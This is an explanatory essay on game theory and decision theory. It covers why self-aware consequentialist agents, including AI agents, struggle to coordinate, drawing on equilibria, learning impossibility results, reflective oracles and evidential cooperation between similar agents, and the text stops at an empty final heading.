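# Why self-aware consequentialist agents may struggle to coordinate when many share an environment

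## Consequentialist agents in a shared environment

Consequentialist agents choose actions for their expected results. When several share an environment, each agent's best plan depends on what the others will do, which depends in turn on what they expect of it. The group can end up with an outcome that every member likes less than another they could have reached, even though no member has made a mistake by its own standards. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the mathematical theory of these situations in 1944. Researchers in game theory and decision theory study them, as do AI researchers, because software agents increasingly interact. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a very short time and trading algorithms played a major part.

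In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses "consequentialist" for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, and so give no weight to how their present options came about. Suppose a thief steals a painting and offers to sell it back for a tenth of its value. A consequentialist owner with no cheaper way to recover it pays, even though the thief created the situation. The owner would have a reason to refuse if paying seemed likely to attract more thieves, because further thefts would be a consequence. Kokotajlo adds the restriction to rule out definitions on which everyone is a consequentialist, since even obeying the moral law could count as a "consequence", and he concedes that the boundary is "somewhat fuzzy". The agent can have any goal, such as money, paperclips or everyone's happiness. Kokotajlo concludes that such agents are both bullies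 and cowards, because they threaten others whenever they expect surrender without retaliation, and surrender to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to them.

Here, a self-aware agent is one whose model of the world includes itself, its own reasoning and the fact that others model it. The agent need not be conscious. A trading program that took into account its rivals' forecasts of its orders would partly meet this definition.

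An environment is multipolar when several agents have power in it and none can impose its plan on the rest, and unipolar when one agent can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* recounts Thomas Hobbes's argument that people without a common ruler will fear that others may cheat or strike first, and will end up in a war of all against all. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign who punishes anyone who breaks a promise. The dominant agent in a unipolar environment can fill this role, but no agent can in a multipolar one, so an agreement between consequentialists there lasts only while each expects to do better by keeping it.

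### Expected utility and equilibrium

To compare actions with uncertain results, decision theorists give each possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. They then weight each utility by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, and the agent takes the action with the largest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks give a 10% chance of death at the second, and cobras give a 20% chance at the third. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the bridges are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Suppose the safe bridge is a day's hike away and the traveller counts the hike as a loss of 0.15: the rocks are now the better choice, at 0.9 against 0.85.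 There is nothing more to work out, because neither rocks nor cobras respond to the traveller's intentions.

In a second version of the problem, there is no hike, but an armed pursuer waits on the far bank at one of the bridges and shoots the traveller if he crosses there. The safe bridge is now a bad choice because it is the obvious one. But the pursuer can work that out too and wait elsewhere, which the traveller can anticipate, and so on without end. An agent's best response is the action with the highest expected utility given what the others do, and in this game each party's best response gives the other a reason to switch bridges. The regress ends if both randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own, and a strategy can assign probabilities to several actions. In the equilibrium for the figures above, the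 traveller takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, while the pursuer waits at them about 40%, 34% and 26% of the time. The traveller then survives about 60% of the time whichever bridge he picks, and the pursuer cannot lower that figure by waiting somewhere else.

When one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, the two have nothing to agree on. But most encounters leave room for mutual gain. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, and the outcomes that allow no such change make up the Pareto frontier.

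### Three games

In each game below, one agent picks a row and the other picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice before choosing. Each cell lists the row agent's utility first.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied the first game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which a prosecutor separately offers each of two prisoners a better deal for testifying against the other.

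| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets one unit more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The argument requires only that each agent know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, so better forecasts of the other agent would not change either's choice.

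Forecasts are everything in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other.

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Straight** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes the right move as "the opposite of what you think the other driver is likely to do". If the other driver goes straight with probability *p*, swerving is worth 2 − *p* and going straight is worth 3 − 13*p*, so going straight is better only when *p* is below 1/12. There are two equilibria without randomising, each with one driver going straight, and the drivers disagree about which is better. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel gets the equilibrium she prefers, unless the other driver does the same at the same time, in which case they crash. Kokotajlo therefore expects commitment races, in which agents compete to bind themselves first.

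In the Stag Hunt, neither player is tempted to exploit the other. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters each prefer a share of a deer to a hare of their own, but a hunter who keeps hunting the deer gets nothing if her partner abandons it.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting the stag together and hunting hares together are both equilibria, and hunting the stag together is the best outcome for each hunter. With these payoffs, the stag is worth the risk only if a hunter is more than two-thirds confident that the other will join her. If she suspects that her partner lacks that confidence, she has good reason to lack it too.

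### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone outside the group would want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. For example, drivers can safely use either side of the road, but only if they all pick the same one. Hammond and colleagues tested this in language models by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are old and had no chance to agree on a convention beforehand, so the result is better evidence of how miscoordination happens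 than of how much risk it poses today. Communication does not always prevent miscoordination, however. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model agents, cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues (2025) of seven systems that split a task among cooperating agents. Over more than 200 tasks, these systems often did only minimally better than a single agent. The causes included conflicting assumptions and information lost between agents, and adjusting the prompts was not enough to remove them.

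Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier when agents' goals differ but overlap. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake. The lake example comes from Piatti and colleagues (2024), who had groups of language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture and a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Even with the best of 15 models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

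The difference in goals can be very small. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent receives that overall quality as utility, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, but the other then does better by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both reach 0. This is the only equilibrium, and each agent gets just 2 there, even though both care almost entirely about quality.

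When agents collude, they cooperate successfully, but at someone else's expense. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Profit margins rose at adopting stations that had local competitors but not at local monopolies, and in markets of two or three stations they rose only if every station had adopted. Software that only helped stations predict demand should have raised a monopolist's margins too, so the pattern suggests that competition weakened, which benefited the stations at drivers' expense. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer the adoption dates from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. For markets with two stations, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* quotes a 28% rise in margins from the 2020 working paper.

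### Why agreement is not automatic

Miscoordination and conflict waste value that the agents could have shared. Two defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma forgo a unit each, and two drivers who crash in Chicken end up 12 units below where swerving would have left them. Agents that can foresee this waste have a motive to prevent it, and some writers hold that sufficiently advanced agents will easily find an agreement that does so.

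Game theorists usually propose repeated play as the first solution. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely and value each round at a fraction γ of the one before. Each follows a "grim trigger" strategy: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Permanent cooperation gives each agent 2 per round, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − γ). A defector gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/2 or more, so two patient agents can sustain it without goodwill or an outside enforcer.

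Conitzer and Oesterheld accept this result but do not think it is enough. They note that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. When a game does repeat, the folk theorems imply that a vast range of outcomes can be equilibria, roughly any feasible outcome that leaves each player no worse off than the others could force it to be. The agents then have to select one, and they may prefer different ones. Cooperation of this kind can also be brittle. In a model by Moon and Conitzer (2015), where news of a defection spreads through a social network, the group switched abruptly from full cooperation to none as the parameters changed gradually.

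Greater capability also helps with some failures more than others. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same of conflict, which stems from the agents' incentives and which greater capability may make worse. The Prisoner's Dilemma table supports the point about incentives, since both agents can see that they would do better if both cooperated, but this gives neither a reason to cooperate.

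An agent that treats the world as fixed never faces this puzzle. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and only has to find the input with the highest score. He never has to think about himself, because he is outside the game. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei, an idealised agent that spreads its belief over every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic.

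Their other character, Emmy, is embedded, meaning that she is part of the environment she acts on. She is too small to hold a full model of that environment, and she cannot fully model herself either ("An agent can't fit inside its own head"). Even simple choices are hard to formalise. If Emmy is offered five dollars or ten and already knows she will take the ten, she gives taking the five a probability of zero. Calculating the expected utility of taking the five by the usual rule of conditional probability then means dividing by zero. Other agents can also reason about her and respond to her beliefs about them. Demski and Garrabrant compare her position to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

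Alexei is unaware of the puzzle, but he still suffers its results. If two drivers like him play Chicken, each with long experience of cars that swerve, each treats the other's swerving as a fact about the road, calculates that going straight is worth nearly 3, and crashes. Afterwards each can revise its estimate of how often cars swerve, but neither can represent the fact that the other driver was making the same calculation about it. AIXI has a precise version of this limitation. It considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it cannot consider an environment that contains a second AIXI.

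## Predicting agents that are predicting you

To choose well, an agent A that shares an environment with an agent B has to forecast what B will do. If B also chooses by forecasting what A will do, A has to forecast B's forecast, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on without end. Game theorists often study this regress through a game called matching pennies, in which two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The players' interests are completely opposed, so all that matters is how well each predicts the other.

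### Simulating the other agent

Suppose both players are programs and each has a copy of the other's code. If only one player simulates the other, it can see which side the other picks and respond. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that if both try this, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and neither ever reaches a decision. A faster computer would not help, because a player that simulates the other step by step needs at least as many steps as the other, plus one more to act on the result. When both do this, each run would have to be longer than the other.

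Both players would still face a problem even if they could know each other's choice without computing it. As with the traveller and his pursuer at the bridges, each player's best response would give the other a reason to switch, so no pair of definite choices makes both forecasts correct.

An agent with limited time has to stop the regress at some depth. Suppose an agent of depth 0 plays heads without predicting its opponent, and an agent of any greater depth assumes its opponent is exactly one level shallower.

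| Depth | Player | Expects the other to play | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mismatcher | (no forecast) | Heads |
| 1 | Matcher | Heads | Heads |
| 2 | Mismatcher | Heads | Tails |
| 3 | Matcher | Tails | Tails |
| 4 | Mismatcher | Tails | Heads |
| 5 | Matcher | Heads | Heads |

Each player in the table beats the one directly above it, so an agent that stops at any given depth loses every time to an opponent one step deeper. But thinking further ahead does not always help. A mismatcher of depth 4 loses to a matcher of depth 1, because both play heads. An agent needs to be exactly one step ahead, so it has to predict how far its opponent will think, which is the original problem again. Wyeth and colleagues find the same game in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to deduce which of two cups his opponent poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent would expect him to think.

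The regress ends if both players toss their coins, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Each player can then correctly predict that the other will play heads with probability 1/2. Game theorists have traditionally assumed that players will choose an equilibrium, but Wyeth and colleagues object that an agent which maximises expected utility given its own beliefs has no evident reason to do so. If an opponent at rock, paper, scissors has usually played rock, such an agent plays paper, whereas the equilibrium strategy is to choose all three equally often. Explaining why agents would reach an equilibrium therefore requires showing how they come to hold correct beliefs about one another.

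### Learning from repeated play

Agents might learn to predict each other from experience. Suppose the same agents play the same game indefinitely and each sees every past move. A strategy is then a rule that assigns probabilities to an agent's next action after each possible history. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the other might be following. After each round, it multiplies each strategy's probability by the probability that strategy gave to the observed move, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, an agent might give equal weight to three possibilities: its opponent always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin each round. After one head, the probability of "always heads" rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and after five heads in a row it is about 97%.

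Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that learning of this kind can succeed. In their model, each agent knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily the others', and plays a best response to its beliefs about the others. The result depends on these beliefs containing a "grain of truth", meaning that they assign some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others have actually chosen. The agents then eventually predict future play accurately, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

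A small prior probability on the opponent's real strategy is enough to limit how often the agent forecasts badly. In the simplest case, the opponent never randomises. Suppose the agent gives the opponent's real strategy a prior probability of 1/1000. The agent's overall forecast is a weighted average over all the strategies it considers, so it must give the opponent's actual sequence of moves a probability of at least 1/1000, however long the sequence becomes. Each time the agent gives the next actual move a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves. This can happen at most nine times, because ten halvings would bring it down to 1/1024. Bad forecasts therefore have to stop. Once they do, each agent is playing a best response to what the other really does, as a Nash equilibrium requires. The agents can still be wrong about how the other would behave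 in situations that never arise.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996) trace Kalai and Lehrer's result to a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. According to the theorem, two observers of the same sequence of events will come to agree about its future if they agree at the outset about which events are possible. Agents that meet this condition have already solved part of the problem. Miller and Sanchirico's own proof of the result makes the role of the condition clearer, and they came to doubt that the result has much relevance.

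The condition is hard to meet because the opponent is also optimising. Its strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, so a prior with a grain of truth has to include the strategies that agents with such priors would choose. Some small sets of strategies achieve this. One example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the set of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other agent defects, and defect forever afterwards. Whatever weights an agent puts on these strategies, one of them is a best response. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this is no longer true if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. The best response is then a strategy outside the set. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies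 that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

### When optimising and predicting conflict

No method of forecasting works against every opponent, so an agent cannot solve the problem by giving some weight to every strategy an opponent could follow. For any method, there is a strategy that plays heads whenever the method gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least 1/2 in every round. An agent can therefore learn to predict only some opponents, and it matters which ones its prior covers.

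Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, asked whether any impartial choice of strategies could meet two conditions at once. He supposed that each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, which it prefers when they are as good as any others. The first condition is that players learn to predict each other whenever both use conventional strategies. The second is that each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to its beliefs. If both conditions held, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would imply that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

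Nachbar calls the sets of conventional strategies neutral if the rule for choosing them ignores the payoffs, treats both players alike and does not depend on how the actions are labelled. Each set must also include trivial variants of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged, and giving a player more actions must never shrink its set. For every strategy that randomises, the set must contain a deterministic strategy that always picks an action the randomising one might have picked. The set of all strategies that remember at most the last ten rounds is neutral, as is the set of all strategies that a finite program can carry out. Nachbar proved that, for neutral sets, no beliefs can satisfy both of his requirements if the players are impatient enough and neither has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever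 the other player does. In matching pennies and several other standard games, the result holds however patient the players are.

The proof for matching pennies starts by assuming that the matcher has a deterministic conventional strategy that is a best response to its beliefs. Swapping heads and tails throughout that strategy gives the mismatcher a strategy that wins every round. By neutrality, the swapped strategy is also conventional, so the matcher must be able to learn to predict it. But a matcher that foresaw losing every round would do better to toss its coin and win half the time, so its original strategy was not a best response. The proof also covers randomising strategies. If one is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might turn out to follow, and neutrality requires at least one of those to be conventional.

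The three possibilities in the earlier example (always heads, always tails, or a coin toss) form a neutral set, but none is a best response for an agent that considers all three possible, because each ignores what the agent learns. The matcher does better by copying what it sees, and the mismatcher by doing the opposite. Suppose both play heads in the first round. Both then expect more heads, so the matcher stays with heads and the mismatcher switches to tails. Having now seen one head and one tail, the matcher is certain that it faces a coin-tosser. It expects every choice to do equally well, so it has no reason to stop playing heads. It can then lose every round to an opponent that keeps playing tails, without ever changing its mind. A larger neutral set does not solve the problem, because more complicated possibilities require a best response that is more complicated still.

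Nachbar claims only that caution and rationality do not rule out failure, not that failure is likely. He also concludes that it would be paradoxical for rationality to require agents to treat every strategy that is optimal for them as one their opponent might be using. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. For play to converge to equilibrium, agents have to be able to learn optimal play, but not every other strategy in the set. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Norman's reply therefore helps most where agents want the same thing and have to settle on how to get it.

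The second impossibility result makes no assumption about the agents' priors. Foster and Young (2001) prove it in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* by making the agents slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat. The matcher wins an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. The mismatcher wins a coke if the matcher played heads and a bag of chips if the matcher played tails. Each player knows only its own tastes.

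Two definite choices can never make both forecasts right, so if both players are predicting well, at least one of them must be randomising. A perfectly rational player randomises only when its options are exactly equal in value. Suppose past play has led the mismatcher to expect heads with probability 0.127. It is willing to randomise only if

0.127 × U(buying a cone) + 0.873 × U(eating chips) = 0.127 × U(drinking a coke) + 0.873 × U(buying a milkshake).

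These two sums need not be equal. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so only finitely many forecasts are possible. If nature drew the utilities from a continuous range before play began, the chance that the sums are equal under any of those forecasts is zero. The player therefore picks one side with certainty, and at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

This reasoning covers players who care only about the current round. Those who look ahead might use conditional strategies that involve no randomising and are predictable at least part of the time. Foster and Young show that, in games like matching pennies, both players could still predict well only if they randomised for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence of probability zero. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every action some probability.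 Each player's payoffs include small random amounts that only that player sees, and the players learn only from each other's actions. Under these conditions, with probability one, some player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to equilibrium. In finite games generally, the same failure has a positive probability if the random amounts added to the payoffs are normally distributed.

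Foster and Young's result depends on perfect rationality. A player willing to give up a tiny amount of utility could toss a coin when its options were nearly equal, and its opponent could learn to expect that. The result is also compatible with play that looks orderly from outside. Under a simple rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as it has in the past. In matching pennies, the overall frequencies of heads and tails then approach those of the equilibrium, even though the players still predict individual rounds poorly.

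### Reflective oracles

Nachbar's theorem does not rule out non-neutral sets of strategies, and researchers have found a very large one. This set relies on a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions that no ordinary program can answer. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program, an input and a number *p*. The oracle returns "yes" if the program outputs 1 on that input with a probability above *p*, and "no" if it outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − *p*. The program can toss coins and query the oracle, even about itself.

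The oracle must sometimes randomise its answers to avoid a contradiction. Leike and colleagues give the example of a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering "no" fails in the same way. But the oracle may randomise when the true probability is exactly the threshold *p*, here 1/2. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so a random answer is allowed, and it is the only consistent one.

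An agent can use the oracle to choose an action without simulating anyone. It builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (value of heads − value of tails + 1),

where the values lie between 0 and 1 and depend on what the other player will do. This probability is above 1/2 if heads is better and below 1/2 if tails is better. The agent queries the oracle with *p* = 1/2 and plays heads if the answer is "yes". When both players of a single round of matching pennies do this, a definite answer for one would make the other's answer false. The answers are consistent only if each player is exactly indifferent, which requires both to play heads half the time. The oracle's random answers thus produce the equilibrium, and neither player had to decide to randomise.

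Leike and colleagues consider every strategy that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can carry out. This set includes all computable strategies, as well as best responses for Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole set. Such an agent can therefore give positive probability to opponents as powerful as itself, which AIXI cannot do.

Wyeth and colleagues explain why neither impossibility result applies to these agents. Nachbar's result requires every randomising strategy to have a deterministic companion, but some in this set have none. Foster and Young's result lets payoffs vary by arbitrary real numbers, whereas this set covers only the countably many games that such programs can generate. The oracle can also adjust the agents' beliefs just enough to make two options exactly equal in value.

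A grain of truth is still not enough when the agents do not know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents who are playing matching pennies without knowing it. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the time, though it could win every round by always playing heads. But each agent's prior makes it nearly certain that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries one and learns that this is false. Thompson sampling fixes this by making the agents experiment enough to learn. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each agent's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response then approaches 1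 over time.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers, though nothing shows when the latest guess is close. Their program keeps a table of provisional answers to a growing list of queries. It checks each table for consistency by running the programs in the queries for a limited number of steps, and it backtracks when it cannot extend a table. The first ten queries alone have more than 10³⁰ possible tables, though the search need not visit them all.

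Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, extended the construction from two actions to any finite number and showed that all their results remain limit-computable. The 2016 paper had concentrated on unknown games and had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth and colleagues filled this gap by proving that Bayesian agents in a known repeated game converge to approximate equilibrium, even if they do not know that the others are Bayesian.

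The weak point is that all the agents must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say that it is hard to see how to justify it, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. There are many reflective oracles, and when a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle can determine which one the agents play. In Chicken, the first driver might swerve under one oracle and the second under another. If each driver relied on the oracle under which the other swerves, neither would swerve and they would crash. Agents built independently may not share an oracle.

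### What accurate prediction costs and achieves

Agents may not have time to find an equilibrium, even when they know every payoff. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that the general problem is complete for a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution that can be found by following a path from a known starting point. Each step is easy to compute, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would also solve every other problem in the class quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result concerns the hardest cases. Two-player games of pure conflict are much easier, and many other games have equilibria that are simple to find. But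 capable agents cannot count on calculating an equilibrium whenever they meet, and when a game has several, they must also agree on one.

Perfect prediction would not guarantee a good outcome either. Suppose two patient agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, and each believes the other will cooperate up to some round and then defect forever. Each is almost certain that the other will first defect in round 10. Its best response is to defect in round 9, which earns 3 instead of 2 in that round and loses nothing later, since it expects cooperation to end anyway. Both therefore defect in round 9, and from then on each correctly expects the other to defect forever. Their beliefs contained a grain of truth, their forecasts became exact and they reached a Nash equilibrium, but they get 1 per round for the rest of the game instead of the 2 they could have had.

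## Agents that recognise their own reasoning in others

Even if an agent cannot simulate another, its own reasoning may be good evidence of how the other will reason. Two AI agents that run the same model will tend to reach the same conclusion from the same facts, so each can treat its own choice as a sign of what the other will choose. Some decision theorists hold that this gives even selfish agents a reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

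### Playing against an exact copy

Suppose an AI agent that cares only about its own payoff plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the payoffs given earlier, against an exact copy of itself. It has proof that the other player runs the same algorithm in the same situation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to contrast two ways of calculating expected utility. Both weight each outcome by its probability given the action, but "given" has a different meaning in each.

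In causal decision theory, an agent treats its action as an intervention from outside and considers only what that action would cause. Its copy chooses separately, so the agent cannot influence it, and the usual argument for defecting applies. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets a payoff of 1.

In evidential decision theory, an agent uses ordinary conditional probability and picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would know that its copy had too and would expect a payoff of 2, compared with 1 if it learned that it had defected. Both copies therefore cooperate and get 2 each, although neither has influenced the other.

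### How much similarity is enough

Most agents that resemble each other are not exact copies. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent's choice matches, whichever choice the first agent makes. For an evidential reasoner,

EU(cooperate) = 2*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 2*q*

EU(defect) = 1*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 2*q* is greater than 3 − 2*q*, so *q* must be above 3/4. The threshold rises with the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If that payoff were 10 instead of 3, *q* would have to exceed 10/11, or about 91%.

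A record of matching choices does not establish a high *q*. Two unconnected agents that each defect 99% of the time will match in about 98% of games, yet neither learns anything about the other from its own choice. An agent's decision should depend on how much its cooperating raises the probability that the other agent cooperates. If that probability is *x* when the first agent cooperates and *y* when it defects, cooperating is worth 2*x* and defecting is worth 3*y* + (1 − *y*), or 1 + 2*y*, so *x* has to exceed *y* by more than 1/2. For an agent that faces either an exact copy or an unconnected stranger, *x* − *y* equals the probability that it faces a copy, so it should cooperate only if it thinks a copy is more likely than not.

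### The causal theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists agree that cooperating would be good news about what the copy will do, but they deny that this is a reason to cooperate. In a standard example, a gene causes both a liking for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Not smoking would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it would not remove the gene. They argue that the agent likewise has no control over the copy's choice, and that it loses one unit by cooperating whatever the copy does. The philosopher David Lewis defended this view.

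Evidential theorists point out that, against exact copies of themselves, evidential reasoners get 2 and causal reasoners get 1. Causal theorists answer that the comparison is unfair, because the evidential reasoner faced a cooperator and could have got 3 by defecting, while the causal reasoner faced a defector and could get at most 1. Evidential theorists reply that no agent ever gets 3 from an exact copy, because any reasoning that led it to defect would have led the copy to defect too. They say the smoking case is different because a smoker who already notices the craving learns nothing more about the gene from the decision itself. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should hold its copy's choice fixed while it considers changing its own.

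Meulemans and colleagues think causal reasoning is right for an agent that is separate from the system it models. But they argue that an embedded agent's deliberation is itself a process inside the universe, so ignoring what it reveals makes predictions worse. A causal theorist can accept this point about prediction and still insist that a good choice depends on what the action would change. Meulemans and colleagues also have practical reasons for building on evidential theory, since it opens new routes to cooperation and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities.

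Some positions fall in between. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, and so cooperates with copies. To apply the theory, the agent must work out what would be true if a fixed algorithm gave an output it does not in fact give, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of how to do this. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Treutlein notes that some variants of causal decision theory also recommend cooperating. Even an orthodox causal reasoner would make its copies cooperative if it could settle their behaviour before being copied, because that decision would cause both to cooperate.

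### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues base their theory of learning agents on evidential reasoning. An agent like AIXI considers many possible environments, each of which gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any action. Their agents instead consider possible universes, which also give probabilities for the agent's own actions. Each agent therefore predicts itself the same way it predicts everything else.

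To choose an action, the agent supposes in turn that it has taken each one, updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, and calculates the reward it should expect. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, then updates on having taken it and on what it observes next. AIXI learns only from observations and rewards, because its own actions give it no evidence about which environment it is in. An embedded agent also learns from its actions, which can rule out universes. If it considers only two universes, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect, supposing that it cooperates rules out the second.

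This calculation would fail for an agent that was already certain it would not take some action, because it would have to divide by zero, as Emmy did with the five-dollar bill. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history and action a positive probability. An agent meets this requirement if it gives some probability to a universe in which everything happens at random.

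Functional similarity is the degree to which two agents' decision processes are alike, so that one's choice is evidence about the other's. Meulemans and colleagues measure it by comparing the probability that an agent follows policy π in environment ν, which includes the other agents, with what that probability would be if the two were unconnected:

S = log [*w*(π, ν) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν))].

The average of S over all combinations is the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment. Suppose the only policies are "always cooperate" and "always defect", and each is equally likely. An agent that is sure it faces a copy gives joint cooperation a probability of 1/2, rather than the 1/4 it would have if the choices were independent, and the average similarity is 1 bit. If the agent thinks a copy and an unconnected stranger are equally likely, it expects a match with probability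 3/4, which is the threshold for cooperation, and the average similarity is about 0.19 bits. But the formula measures any kind of dependence, so an agent that was sure the other would do the opposite would also score 1 bit, even though it would do better to defect.

When an agent's beliefs contain no such dependence, it behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Meulemans and colleagues expect dependence to be common, because agents can share an origin, such as AI agents built on the same base model, or can arrive separately at the same solution to a problem. They also argue that a universe with two copies of one agent takes roughly half as long to describe as a universe with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will favour the universe with the copies.

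### Equilibria between similar agents

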